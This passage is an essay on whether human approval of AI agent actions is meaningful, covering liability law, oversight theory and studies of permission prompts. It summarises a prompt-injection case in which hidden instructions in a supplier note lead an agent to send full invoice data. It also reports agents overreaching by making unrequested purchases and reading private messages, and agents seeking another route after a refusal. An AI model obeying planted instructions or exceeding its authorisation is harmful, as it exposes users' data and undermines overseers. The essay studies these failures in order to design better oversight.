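Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that the Act puts this duty in the right place. They argue that its focus on providers doesn't deal adequately with the design and context that cause the bias. A provider that builds an excellent screen may still have no say in how many cases the clerk gets in a day. They also question whether the law should require only awareness of the bias rather than regulate the risk itself, and they expect awareness to be hard to enforce. They want the technical standards that will spell out the Act's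 requirements to refer to current research on how people work with AI.

Their objection is good, even though explaining automation bias did help Skitka's students a little. A provider could comply by showing a short training video, and the clerk could finish it fully aware of the bias and still approve the dismissal. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can leave people with "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". The Act's own duties at least fall on the organisations and not on the clerk.

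### Who pays for the 48,000 euros?

None of these rules determines who bears the loss when the clerk approves a payment to a thief. The company still owes the supplier the price, whether or not anyone was careless, so it has to absorb the loss or recover the money from someone else.

In English and American law, a claim against a careless person is usually for negligence. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused the harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is careless if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Courts seldom calculate this literally, but the test works well for the phone call in the earlier invented example. The call would have taken about 5 euros' worth of the clerk's time and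 saved the company an average of 38.40 euros, so she should have made it, even though her own expected saving was only 4 euros.

That calculation assumes she had ten minutes and a phone number. A court would normally ask what a reasonable person could have done in her position. A clerk who had eight seconds and could not see the new account number has a strong defence. The company would have more trouble defending the finance director's decision to give her so little time.

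Negligence law also has an answer to the puzzle about the clerk with the crossword, whose phone call might not have exposed the fraud anyway. A civil court usually only has to decide what would probably have happened. If such calls expose four frauds in five, hers would probably have exposed this one, so the court can treat her carelessness as the cause of the whole loss. But if even careful reviewers at a weak gate caught only 14 per cent of the bad actions, a claimant could not show that careful reading would probably have made a difference, and would do better to sue whoever relied on the gate.

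Outsiders who are harmed usually claim against the employer. Suppose another agent controls a crane in the warehouse, and the clerk carelessly approves an instruction that makes the crane drop a pallet on a visiting driver. Under vicarious liability, the company has to compensate the driver for the clerk's negligence at work, even if it chose, trained and supervised her well, so payment of his hospital bills doesn't depend on what she can afford.

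Whether the company can recover the money from her depends on the country. English law allows this in principle, though employers rarely try it. German labour courts generally make an employee pay nothing for slight carelessness, a share for ordinary carelessness, and often the full amount for gross carelessness. This scale roughly matches the moral difference between the clerk who had only eight seconds to decide and the clerk who had an hour but spent it on a crossword.

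A company can't avoid paying by removing human approval. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. No employee had approved the chatbot's answer. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. So a civil court can often make someone pay even if nobody approved the action, but that doesn't mean the person or company that pays deserves blame.

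Criminal law is less flexible because most serious crimes require some form of guilty mind. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers AI agents that hire people to carry out parts of a crime without telling them what they are doing. Krook writes that their liability is likely to depend on what they knew. By the same reasoning, a clerk who unknowingly sends money to a fraudster hasn't joined in the fraud. Krook sees a responsibility gap here and proposes strict liability, which needs no proof of fault, for users who run commonly known risks. Such a rule could punish careful approvers as well as careless ones, so it would need to define those risks narrowly.

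### When the agent itself is the defective product

The injured driver may also have a claim against the company that made the crane's agent. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. He would have to show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused his injury, but not that the company was careless. If the technical evidence is too complex, a court can in some circumstances presume the defect or the causal link.

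The clerk's approval wouldn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for the full damage even if someone else's act or omission contributed to it, though it may try to recover part of the money from the company afterwards. A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was at fault, so someone who approves an action that then injures her could receive less.

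A court deciding whether a product is defective has to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it. A manufacturer whose data shows that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts should expect that one of them will approve a dangerous action without reading the prompt. A claimant could argue that an agent isn't safe enough if its only protection is a prompt that most people ignore. No court is publicly known to have ruled on that argument yet.

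The directive won't help the company recover its 48,000 euros, because it only compensates individuals for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. The company has to rely on its contract with the vendor, which may well require the company to review every payment. If so, the gate has shifted the loss to the company, even if the vendor's prompt didn't show the new account number.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made negligence claims easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could sometimes have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

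The draft's preamble excluded harm caused by a human assessment and a human act if the AI had only provided information or advice, because the damage could then be traced back to a person. A company could have argued that its clerk's click to approve an action put the case outside the directive. If the argument had succeeded, the victim would have lost the directive's help with evidence, even though the clerk might have known no more about the agent than the victim did.

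### The lawyer who signed

American courts have already dealt with many people who signed an AI's work without checking it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that she has made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The US Supreme Court held in 1989 that the signer can't delegate this duty to a trusted colleague.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a passenger's claim against an airline and cited several court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading the cases. Neither the airline's lawyers nor the judge could find them. The judge found that Schwartz and LoDuca had acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the cases after the court had questioned them, and fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

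LoDuca couldn't excuse himself by saying he hadn't read the cases, because his breach was failing to read them. Many courts have since punished lawyers for similar filings. California has gone further with a new law that, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*, stops lawyers from "fully handing over core legal work" to AI.

The rule is harsh but usually fair to lawyers. A lawyer knows what her signature means, can look up a case in minutes, and can refuse to sign. If she made a reasonable inquiry and still missed something, she has a defence. The same rule would be much less fair to a clerk who has eight seconds to approve, because she would be certifying that she had made an inquiry her employer had made impossible.

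A rule that punishes people for signing without checking works best if someone else is going to check what they signed. As Schwartz's opponents, the airline's lawyers had good reason to look up each case he cited, so a false citation was likely to come to light. Nobody has a similar reason to look up the clerk's routine approvals.

### A third for Tesla

Courts can also divide the cost of an accident between a person and the maker of a machine. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went straight through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the vehicle, and seriously injured her boyfriend.

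In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It set compensation at about 129 million dollars, so Tesla's share was about 43 million. The jury added 200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla had argued that McGee alone was to blame because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. Tesla said it would appeal.

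After the Uber crash, only the safety driver was convicted of a crime. In *Benavides*, a civil jury could find the driver, McGee, mostly at fault and still make the manufacturer pay for its share. The percentages of fault have to add up to 100 because the jury uses them to divide the damages, so they don't measure how much moral blame McGee deserved.

McGee was supervising the car but hadn't approved its drive through the junction, so the verdict is an uncertain guide to how a jury would treat an approval gate. If the car had stopped for his approval and he had given it with his head under the dashboard, a jury might have blamed him even more, but it might also have asked why the car accepted approval from someone who couldn't see the road.

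### Which rules make it worth checking?

A company that gives its clerk an hour and a telephone for each approval spends far more than one that gives its clerk eight seconds, so it needs some benefit in return.

Negligence law rewards careful review fairly well. If the careful clerk still pays a thief, she probably wasn't negligent, and neither was the company. Rule 11 gives a careful lawyer the same kind of protection. California's privacy rules and SB 947 also favour the first company, because only its clerk has analysed or corroborated anything. The general British test and Article 22 should too, but they depend more on how a court or regulator interprets "meaningful" and "solely".

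The AI Act puts more weight on how well the deployer prepares the person overseeing the system than on how well she checks. A deployer that chooses a competent person, trains her and supports her properly has met its duty to staff the oversight, even if she approves the next request without reading it. Product liability gives the manufacturer a reason to build a better approval gate, but the manufacturer pays the injured driver whether or not the clerk checked.

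A signature alone is enough to pass the British intelligence services' test, and both companies would pass it. It may also be enough for a vendor whose contract makes the customer responsible for every approved payment. It would probably have helped defendants under the abandoned AI Liability Directive too.

A logged approval can be enough under the stricter rules as well, if an investigator sees a name in the log and looks no further. SB 947 makes that less likely, because an employer that relied on the machine has to prove that somebody corroborated the result. An employer that kept only the clerk's name and the time she clicked may lose even if she did corroborate it.

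## What makes approval a real decision?

An employer who has to prove that a clerk really reviewed a dismissal needs to know what a real review involves. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can do something that makes a relevant difference.
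- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including which action would prevent the harm.
- **Self-control:** she can choose any of the available actions and carry it out, which requires her to be alert and free to act.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to do the job properly.

On their account, the first three conditions are enough to make her morally responsible, but she also needs the fourth to be effective. The clerk who did a crossword instead of ringing the supplier met only the first three, so she was responsible for the approval but ineffective as a safeguard.

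The definition of epistemic access requires that the person "has" sufficient knowledge. Taken literally, this would excuse the clerk with the crossword, who never found out whose account it was because she didn't ring. It makes more sense to count what she could have found out with reasonable effort.

Sterz and colleagues leave the conditions vague on purpose, since a factory robot and a university admissions office need different amounts of each. At a particular approval gate, an auditor could test them:

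| Condition | Test at the payment gate | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Refuse ten payments and follow the money | Some go out anyway |
| Epistemic access | Give a careful clerk good and bad payments, with her usual screen, files and phone | She can't tell them apart |
| Self-control | Compare her catch rate in the morning and late afternoon | It collapses after lunch |
| Fitting intentions | Read her targets and ask what happened to the last person who refused | Her bonus depends on payments cleared |

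If refusing changes nothing, the approver has the kind of pseudo-choice that worried Faas and colleagues. But the choice is still real when refusing is only unpleasant. For example, a clerk can hold a payment even if it means an awkward call from the supplier.

The 2026 framework *Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Gaube and colleagues, builds on the four conditions but divides them differently. To monitor a system, people must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they must be able and willing to act, and a workable action must exist. Separating the three problems with information is useful because each has a different remedy. The clerk's screen may omit the new account number, show it in small grey type, or show it clearly but make it look like a routine change.

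Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. That check is useful because a clerk could seem to meet all four conditions and still miss most thefts.

### 240 cases a day

Time is the easiest thing to check, and a company can check it before buying the agent. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on approvals and 90 seconds on each case can decide 240 cases a day (6 × 3,600 / 90). If the agent sends her 2,000 a day, she has 10.8 seconds for each. To keep the 90 seconds, the company needs nine reviewers, since 2,000 / 240 is about 8.3.

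Even 90 seconds is only enough time to read a screen and perhaps open a file. If each case needs a ten-minute phone call, a reviewer can handle 36 cases in the same six hours. A company that can't hire more reviewers has to send each one fewer cases.

### Stopping less often

Singapore's government recommends choosing the stops carefully. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, warns that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. It recommends that organisations:

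- require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions;
- enforce approval in the system where possible, instead of relying on written instructions to the agent;
- test before deployment that the human check works, for example by attempting forbidden actions;
- audit human oversight regularly to see whether it is still effective.

Withers' *Singapore's framework for agentic AI systems*, a law firm's summary of the framework's first version, adds that approval requests should be contextual and easy to understand.

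The current version also suggests monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. Response times can expose a reviewer who takes 1.2 seconds, but someone who takes 40 seconds may have spent that time on something else. An override rate has the same weakness as an approval rate, because it doesn't show whether reviewers refused the right actions.

One of IMDA's case studies describes how Dayos, a software company based in Singapore, sorted IT requests to decide what its own agent could do. Dayos asked how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. For about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, the agent acts without an engineer's approval, but a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a repair, which an engineer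 must approve. The agent doesn't handle the riskiest 10 per cent, such as security changes.

So Dayos uses approval only for moderate risks. This is sensible if reviewers miss a good share of bad actions, because mistakes too serious to allow need a stronger safeguard. The case study doesn't report how many mistakes the engineers catch, so it shows that a company can sort its actions this way, but not that the sorting made them safer.

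Having fewer gates also makes it more important to sort actions correctly. Dayos treats a password reset as fully reversible, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, the impostor may copy the customer database before anyone changes the password back, and that theft can't be undone. Software makers could help by showing users more clearly which actions they can undo, as Salerno and colleagues advise.

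### Consequences instead of commands

Some harmful actions look harmless to the person approving them because the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so a person who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

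Eighty volunteers each saw one of four kinds of permission prompt and judged six acceptable requests and six that broke the user's instructions. The simplest prompt briefly described the action. The second added the action's exact details, and the third added the user's original instructions and a log of every step. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but combined the relevant ones to explain what the action would do. In the invoice case, it stated that the attachment came from the full invoice data and would go to the auditor.

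| Prompt | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Statement of the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of the consequence statement over the full log is less certain. After adjustment, the statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The statement didn't help when the problem depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with either prompt.

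Reviewers took longer with the better prompts and refused more good requests. In six hours, a reviewer could make about 1,300 decisions at 16.3 seconds each, but only about 650 at 33.2 seconds. At the study's refusal rates, the consequence statement would hold up about 58 more of every 1,000 genuine payments than the short description. These rates may not apply to a real accounts department, because half of the requests in the study were bad. People who rarely see a bad request would probably refuse both good and bad requests less often.

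### Information the agent didn't write

A clear description of the consequences doesn't help if the agent that wrote it has misunderstood what it is doing. Hossain and colleagues therefore used a separate monitor that records the agent's actual calls and traces where each file came from, without reading the agent's account of its work.

The monitor detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations in a separate test. If it misses one, the reviewer won't see a warning. If reviewers refused 75.8 per cent of the violations it describes and approved all those it misses, they would stop about 68 per cent of all violations (0.892 × 0.758).

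Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. For one agent, the share of runs with a forbidden effect fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent, with a small loss of legitimate work. When a user has given a clear rule such as "summary totals only", software may be able to enforce it without a person's approval. A reviewer can contribute more when no written rule fits the case, or when the decisive fact is outside the computer and someone has to phone to check it.

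### Asking before the end

The timing of a request also matters. If an agent misreads an instruction at the second step and asks for approval at the twelfth, the user has to find the error and have most of the work redone. Such errors are common in long tasks. An agent with an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each step right has about a 35 per cent chance of completing ten steps without a mistake (0.9¹⁰).

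Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model for deciding when an agent should stop and ask the user to check its work. They used the time a check takes, the time it takes to find and redo a mistake, and the probability that each step is right to calculate which stopping points should make the whole task shortest. They tested the model with 48 people who supervised simulated agents shopping online, editing images and playing a cooking video game.

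Checking during the task took 13.54 per cent less time on average than checking only at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it. Each check was quicker because people had fewer steps to look back over. The extra checks reduced the time by about 29 per cent when the agent's mistake came early, but increased it by 4.5 per cent when the mistake came late.

These results are about time and preference, and don't show that people would refuse more dangerous actions. The work the agents got wrong could also be redone. Still, the study weakens the complaint that every extra stop slows people down. It also fits with the finding that Claude Code users are more willing to reject a plan than a single action.

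People weren't good at judging which tasks needed checking. Many thought the shopping task was trivial and expected few interruptions, but the agent often got it wrong. If a company lets users choose when the agent stops for approval, they may therefore choose too few stops for tasks that look easy but aren't.

### Thinking first and writing it down

An agent's proposal can influence the reviewer before she has looked at the evidence. Sterz and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) as evidence that making people think about a case before they decide can partly counter this influence. However, people find systems that make them do this less acceptable.

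A reviewer at an approval gate can't form a completely independent view, because the request tells her what the agent wants to do, but she can answer one question independently. Before the software shows the clerk the account number in the agent's request, it could ask her to enter the one from the company's last payment to the supplier. She would then see for herself that the numbers differ. This would take perhaps half a minute, which is reasonable for large payments but a nuisance for small purchases such as printer paper.

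Asking for written reasons can also help, but only if the company asks the clerk for a short reason both when she holds a payment and when she approves it. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report whenever they overrule a system may stop overruling it. The American order on anti-drone systems could have the same effect. The clerk's reason should be specific enough for an auditor to verify, such as "rang Ms Weber at 10.40 on the number in the 2023 contract" rather than "checked".

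### Room to refuse

A reviewer may understand the danger and still approve because refusing would get her into trouble. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting an AI system's output quickly. Sterz and colleagues describe another conflict, in which the same person does the work and oversees it. A manager who needs suppliers paid by Friday is a poor choice to decide which payments should be delayed.

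*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that overseers could be more likely to have the right intentions if their work is motivating and satisfying, though this can't rule out bad intentions. A company could start by leaving held payments out of the clerk's speed targets and having someone else deal with the annoyed supplier. Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. Otherwise, if the clerk refuses a payment, the agent may look for another way to make it.

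There is less evidence here than for the design of prompts. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County often declined to investigate and were fairly good at resisting wrong scores, but they had better information than most reviewers. When refusing is painless, the clerk may leave good suppliers waiting, so the manager should still ask about wrong refusals without treating every honest mistake as misconduct.

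### Planting bad payments

A company can test whether its approvers catch bad requests by planting some among the real ones. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. If an auditor plants invoices with changed bank details, the payment software must cancel any that the clerk approves, so that no money is sent.

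A few planted invoices give only a rough estimate of the clerk's catch rate. If she catches 16 out of 20, her measured rate is 80 per cent, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 58 to 92. If she catches 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71 to 87. At 240 payments a day, with one in 100 planted, she will see 20 planted ones in a little over eight working days and 100 in about 42.

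The auditor also has to record how many genuine payments the clerk wrongly holds. Even then, the test covers only the frauds the auditor thought of, and the clerk may read more carefully because she knows that some of the invoices are planted. That extra care is welcome, but it will disappear if the company stops planting them.

Catching a planted invoice also gives the clerk feedback she rarely gets from real work. But the company shouldn't punish her for a low catch rate before checking whether anyone could do better. If a careful colleague with plenty of time misses the same invoices, the problem is probably the screen.

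### The 48,000-euro payment again

The company can redesign the gate to let the clerk stop the thief. Suppose the agent prepares 2,000 payments a day, and 20 of them go to accounts that have changed since the last payment. The software holds those 20, and the agent has no other way to send payments to the bank.

The prompt for the 48,000-euro payment reads: "This payment goes to an account we have never paid. The account number changed on Tuesday, after an email." Below that, the clerk sees the old and new account numbers side by side, taken from the bank's records rather than the agent's summary. She also sees the supplier's phone number from the original contract, because in one version of the theft the fraudster had already changed the phone number in the supplier's file, so she can't rely on that one alone.

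The approver can press "hold" as easily as "approve". To approve a payment, she has to enter who she spoke to and when. If she can't reach anyone, the payment waits and a colleague tells the supplier why.

Twenty calls of ten minutes take 200 of the clerk's 360 minutes, which leaves 160. At 90 seconds each, she can also review about 106 other payments, such as first payments to new suppliers. The remaining 1,874 go out without her approval. Some of those may be fraudulent, and under the earlier assumption, her calls will miss one in five frauds among the changed accounts. But when she approves a changed account, she has had the time and information to make a decision.

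### Is this too expensive?

Someone who runs a busy department could object that hardly any approval gate will meet these conditions. The company would have to pay nine reviewers, and if it had wanted to spend that much on checking, it might not have bought the agent.

The redesigned payment gate is much cheaper than that. Each call takes about 5 euros of the clerk's time, so 20 calls cost 100 euros a day. If one changed account in 50 is fraudulent, as in the earlier invented example, the company faces an average of 0.4 frauds a day. Even if the average payment is only 5,000 euros, the calls save 0.4 × 0.8 × 5,000 = 1,600 euros a day.

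The objection is stronger when nearly every case matters. If 2,000 people a day apply for urgent medical treatment, an organisation can't pick out 20 and ignore the rest. It needs at least the nine reviewers. If it hires only one, it has decided that most applicants won't get a proper review. That decision may be defensible when money is short, but the reviewer's 2,000 approvals don't help justify it.

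Meeting the conditions also takes continuing effort. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it. The clerk learned to recognize suspicious invoices by processing thousands of invoices. Her successor may never process any, so the company will have to provide practice that is now needed only for supervising the agent.

### When stopping does the damage

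An approval gate works best when little can go wrong while the agent waits. Suppose an agent is moving the records of 4,000 suppliers from a company's old accounts program to a new one, deleting each old record as it goes. At the 2,500th record, it finds two suppliers with the same name and stops for approval. The clerk has gone home, so the next morning neither program has a complete list of suppliers, and the day's payments fail.

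If she simply says no, the records stay split between the two programs. She has to either let the agent finish or put everything back, and she can put it back only if somebody kept a copy.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act refers to a stop button that lets a system "come to a halt in a safe state". Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international report on AI safety research, list interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles for managing AI agents. The separation is useful because a person may have the authority to stop an agent that its designers never made safe to interrupt.

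The designer could have the agent copy all the supplier records, check the copies, list any problems and ask for approval once, before deleting anything. Databases handle important changes in a similar way, either completing the whole change or leaving everything as it was. With a single approval, though, the clerk has to judge a bigger job at once. The agent also needs instructions for anything unexpected that happens after she approves, such as leaving a doubtful record in place and continuing with the others.

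Some machines can't prepare everything in advance. If the warehouse crane stops for approval with a pallet in the air, the driver underneath is in more danger than if it had carried on. Its designer has to decide where the crane can safely put the load down, and make it go there before it requests approval.

If the approval gate is in the wrong place, the person who answers the prompt may have only bad options. Suppose an agent starts deleting supplier records before it asks for approval, and a clerk arrives to find the records split in two. Because suppliers are waiting to be paid, she may let the agent finish without checking the duplicate names. If it then merges two suppliers and pays the wrong one, she is partly responsible, but whoever let the agent start deleting records before asking is more responsible.

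## Can people stay responsible without approving each action?

The person who let the agent delete supplier records before asking made the important decision long before the clerk saw a prompt. Some philosophers and engineers therefore think people should decide in advance what an agent may do and answer for those decisions, instead of approving each action.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate by agreeing on rules rather than approving every action. It proposes that an agent may act alone only if the action passes four tests. For a payment, these would roughly be whether the user meant it (semantic), whether the evidence supports it (evidentiary), whether the right steps came first (procedural), and whether company policy allows it (institutional). At the edge of these limits the agent must ask, and beyond them it must refer the matter to someone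 or do nothing.

Software can often only estimate whether an action passes, so the confidence required rises with the possible harm. Confidence of 95 per cent might be enough for a 12-euro order of printer paper, where the average loss is at most 60 cents. For the 48,000-euro payment, the average loss would be up to 2,400 euros. At 99.9 per cent, that falls to 48 euros, provided the software's confidence estimates are accurate.

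### The secretary agent

Baum, Kiener, Langer and Laux analyze how setting rules in advance would affect responsibility. In their main example, the head of a research group has an AI agent that sorts her messages, drafts replies and declines meetings. It handles dozens of items an hour, so if she had to approve each one, she might as well do the work herself.

Baum and colleagues describe a failure that an approval gate would probably miss. Over a week, an AI agent declines several meetings for its user, each for a decent reason, such as a full diary. Most of the people it turns away are her students, because students tend to ask at short notice. She could approve every refusal, see nothing wrong with any of them, and still neglect her students.

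They explain this with a distinction between proximal reasons, which concern the next action, and distal reasons, such as plans, values and the duties of a job. A self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly but ignore its driver's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. They want the person in charge, whom they call the principal, to put her distal reasons into a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It has four kinds of content, which for the secretary agent might look like this:

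| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Answer routine messages within a day |
| Authorisation boundaries | Decline meetings if necessary, but never send out unpublished work |
| Considerations | Supervising students matters more than talking to journalists |
| Escalation triggers | Ask before declining the same student twice |

The agent acts within the agenda. Afterwards, the principal inspects what it did, looking for patterns as well as single mistakes, and revises the agenda. She may discover commitments she had never written down, like the one to her students, because seeing the agent break them bothers her.

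The escalation triggers are approval gates in places she has chosen, so this proposal keeps the stop. The software has to preserve her reasons and their exceptions, keep records she can read, and apply her revisions promptly, which is a lot to require. An agent may create other agents to help it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests giving each helper permissions no wider than those of the agent that created it, so that the responsible person can limit or stop them all at once.

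Baum and colleagues think current systems probably don't meet their demands. They say that if high-risk agents can't be overseen effectively unless those demands are met, organisations should wait to deploy them. A company that cited their argument to remove its approval gates today would be ignoring that advice.

### Answering without fault

Suppose the principal writes a sensible agenda and inspects the results carefully, but the agent exposes a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. She had no control over the disclosure, so Matthias would see a responsibility gap. Baum and colleagues say she is still answerable for the disclosure, even though she did nothing wrong. They call this strict moral answerability.

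In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He illustrates this with the philosopher Bernard Williams's story of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver meets both conditions, so the child's parents may ask him to explain what happened, and he would insult them if he replied that it had nothing to do with him.

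Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If I had good reason to take my children to the beach and couldn't, the same reason now supports doing the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. For the driver, the next best thing after the accident includes answering to the parents.

The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees because he thinks a person is answerable only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what she did, and she has no such opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that she had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions against harms of that type. The driver could do this by maintaining the lorry and driving carefully, and the principal can do it by writing, inspecting and revising the agenda.

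Kiener admits that this argument isn't conclusive. Someone could say that the driver owes the parents honesty and kindness without being responsible for the death. But a passer-by who saw the accident doesn't owe them the same explanation, so causing the harm does seem to matter. An innocent person also has to do fairly little under this view. She can escape blame by showing that she took care, which would make no difference under strict liability.

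According to Kiener, an answer like "I did my best, but I failed" is sometimes enough to satisfy strict answerability. This makes strict answerability easier to accept, but less useful to the person harmed. A collaborator whose unpublished results are now public might reasonably want more.

### Four kinds of failure

Baum and colleagues list four ways their arrangement can fail, and say who has to answer for each:

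| Failure | What has gone wrong | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda leaves out something it should cover, such as students | The principal |
| Translation | The software can't turn the agenda into something the agent can follow | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent doesn't keep to the agenda | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody compares what the agent did with the agenda | The principal, or the provider if the records are unreadable |

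The table is a better starting point for an investigation than a record of who clicked "approve", although its categories can be hard to tell apart. If the principal wrote "put students first" and the agent declined a former student, she can blame the agent for misreading her instruction, and the provider can blame her for being vague. Baum and colleagues accept that both may be fully answerable for the same harm.

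They also limit their account to a single human principal, so it doesn't yet cover shared oversight or an organisation acting as the principal. That excludes most companies, including one where a finance director writes the rules and a clerk handles the exceptions.

### Luck and paperwork

Two group leaders might write the same agenda, but only one leader's agent meets a case the agenda doesn't cover. It seems unfair that only that leader should have to answer for the gap. Baum and colleagues reply that answerability comes with the role and doesn't depend on how things turn out. In their view, luck affects whether a leader can justify what happened, excuse it, or do neither, and anyone who takes on a role accepts some luck with it. This only partly answers the objection, because the other leader has harmed nobody and will probably never have to explain her equally incomplete agenda.

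Another objection is that an agenda can create an illusion of control. A company could have a well-written policy, regular inspections and a record of revisions without anyone changing what the agent does. Baum and colleagues say that their framework makes such "oversight theatre" easier to spot, though it does not prevent it, because a real agenda contains reasons and a real inspection looks for patterns. They add that the principal remains answerable even if the paperwork is perfect.

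The same is true of an approval gate that people click through, but a careless rule can do more damage than a careless approval of one payment, because the rule lets through every payment of that kind until someone notices.

### 113 people and 18 actions

Yan's experiment shows what happened when ordinary people wrote rules for an agent. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. It took or proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 went beyond what anyone had requested, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan compared three arrangements:

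| Arrangement | People | Overreach blocked | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Write standing rules first | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 |

After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95 per cent interval: 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

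The rule-writers chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

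Both actions that read private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything useful. Only 10 of the 35 people chose it. If all 35 had, the group would have blocked about 54 per cent of the overreach instead of 40. But they couldn't have known this in advance, and the 16 "never" rules stopped 11 actions that the tasks required, along with 31 that were overreach.

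When prompted about an overreach action, the rule-writers approved it 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for people who reviewed every action individually. Approval fatigue is a poor explanation, because the rule-writers saw fewer prompts. The rule-writers most likely to refuse may have chosen "never" and so seen no prompt, which could explain part of the gap. But that can't explain why the rule-writers blocked less overall, since that figure includes everything "never" stopped. Perhaps people who had written a rule took the prompt as a sign that the action was within bounds, but Yan's design can't show this.

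Some rule-writers approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day began, participants said how they wanted the agent to handle some of the same actions. In 56 cases, a rule-writer had answered "never" for an overreach action but later received a prompt for it under an "ask" rule. The rule-writer approved the action in 24 of those cases. Rule-writers reported feeling in control, much as the other groups did.

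This small study is a single-author preprint. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, and participants had nothing at stake. Yan recruited 19 of the 35 rule-writers in a later round that assigned everyone to that group, so assignment wasn't fully random. The gap was 25 points among the 94 people recruited before that round, so the later recruits don't explain the result.

The experiment also tests only part of what Baum and colleagues propose. Participants couldn't state purposes, give reasons, or revise their rules after seeing what happened. Someone who found out that the agent had read her private messages might well change that rule to "never". But writing a normative agenda is much harder than choosing one of three words four times, and most participants kept even those decisions for themselves.

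The finance director would be right to choose "ask" for payments to changed accounts, because a clerk can ring the supplier to confirm the change. But an "ask" rule only pauses the action for approval, and the protection depends on what the person does when the prompt arrives.

### A check in place of a click

Automated checks like Anthropic's, now the default in Claude Code on several paid plans, avoid that problem by not asking the user to approve each action. If the check blocks an action, Claude tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

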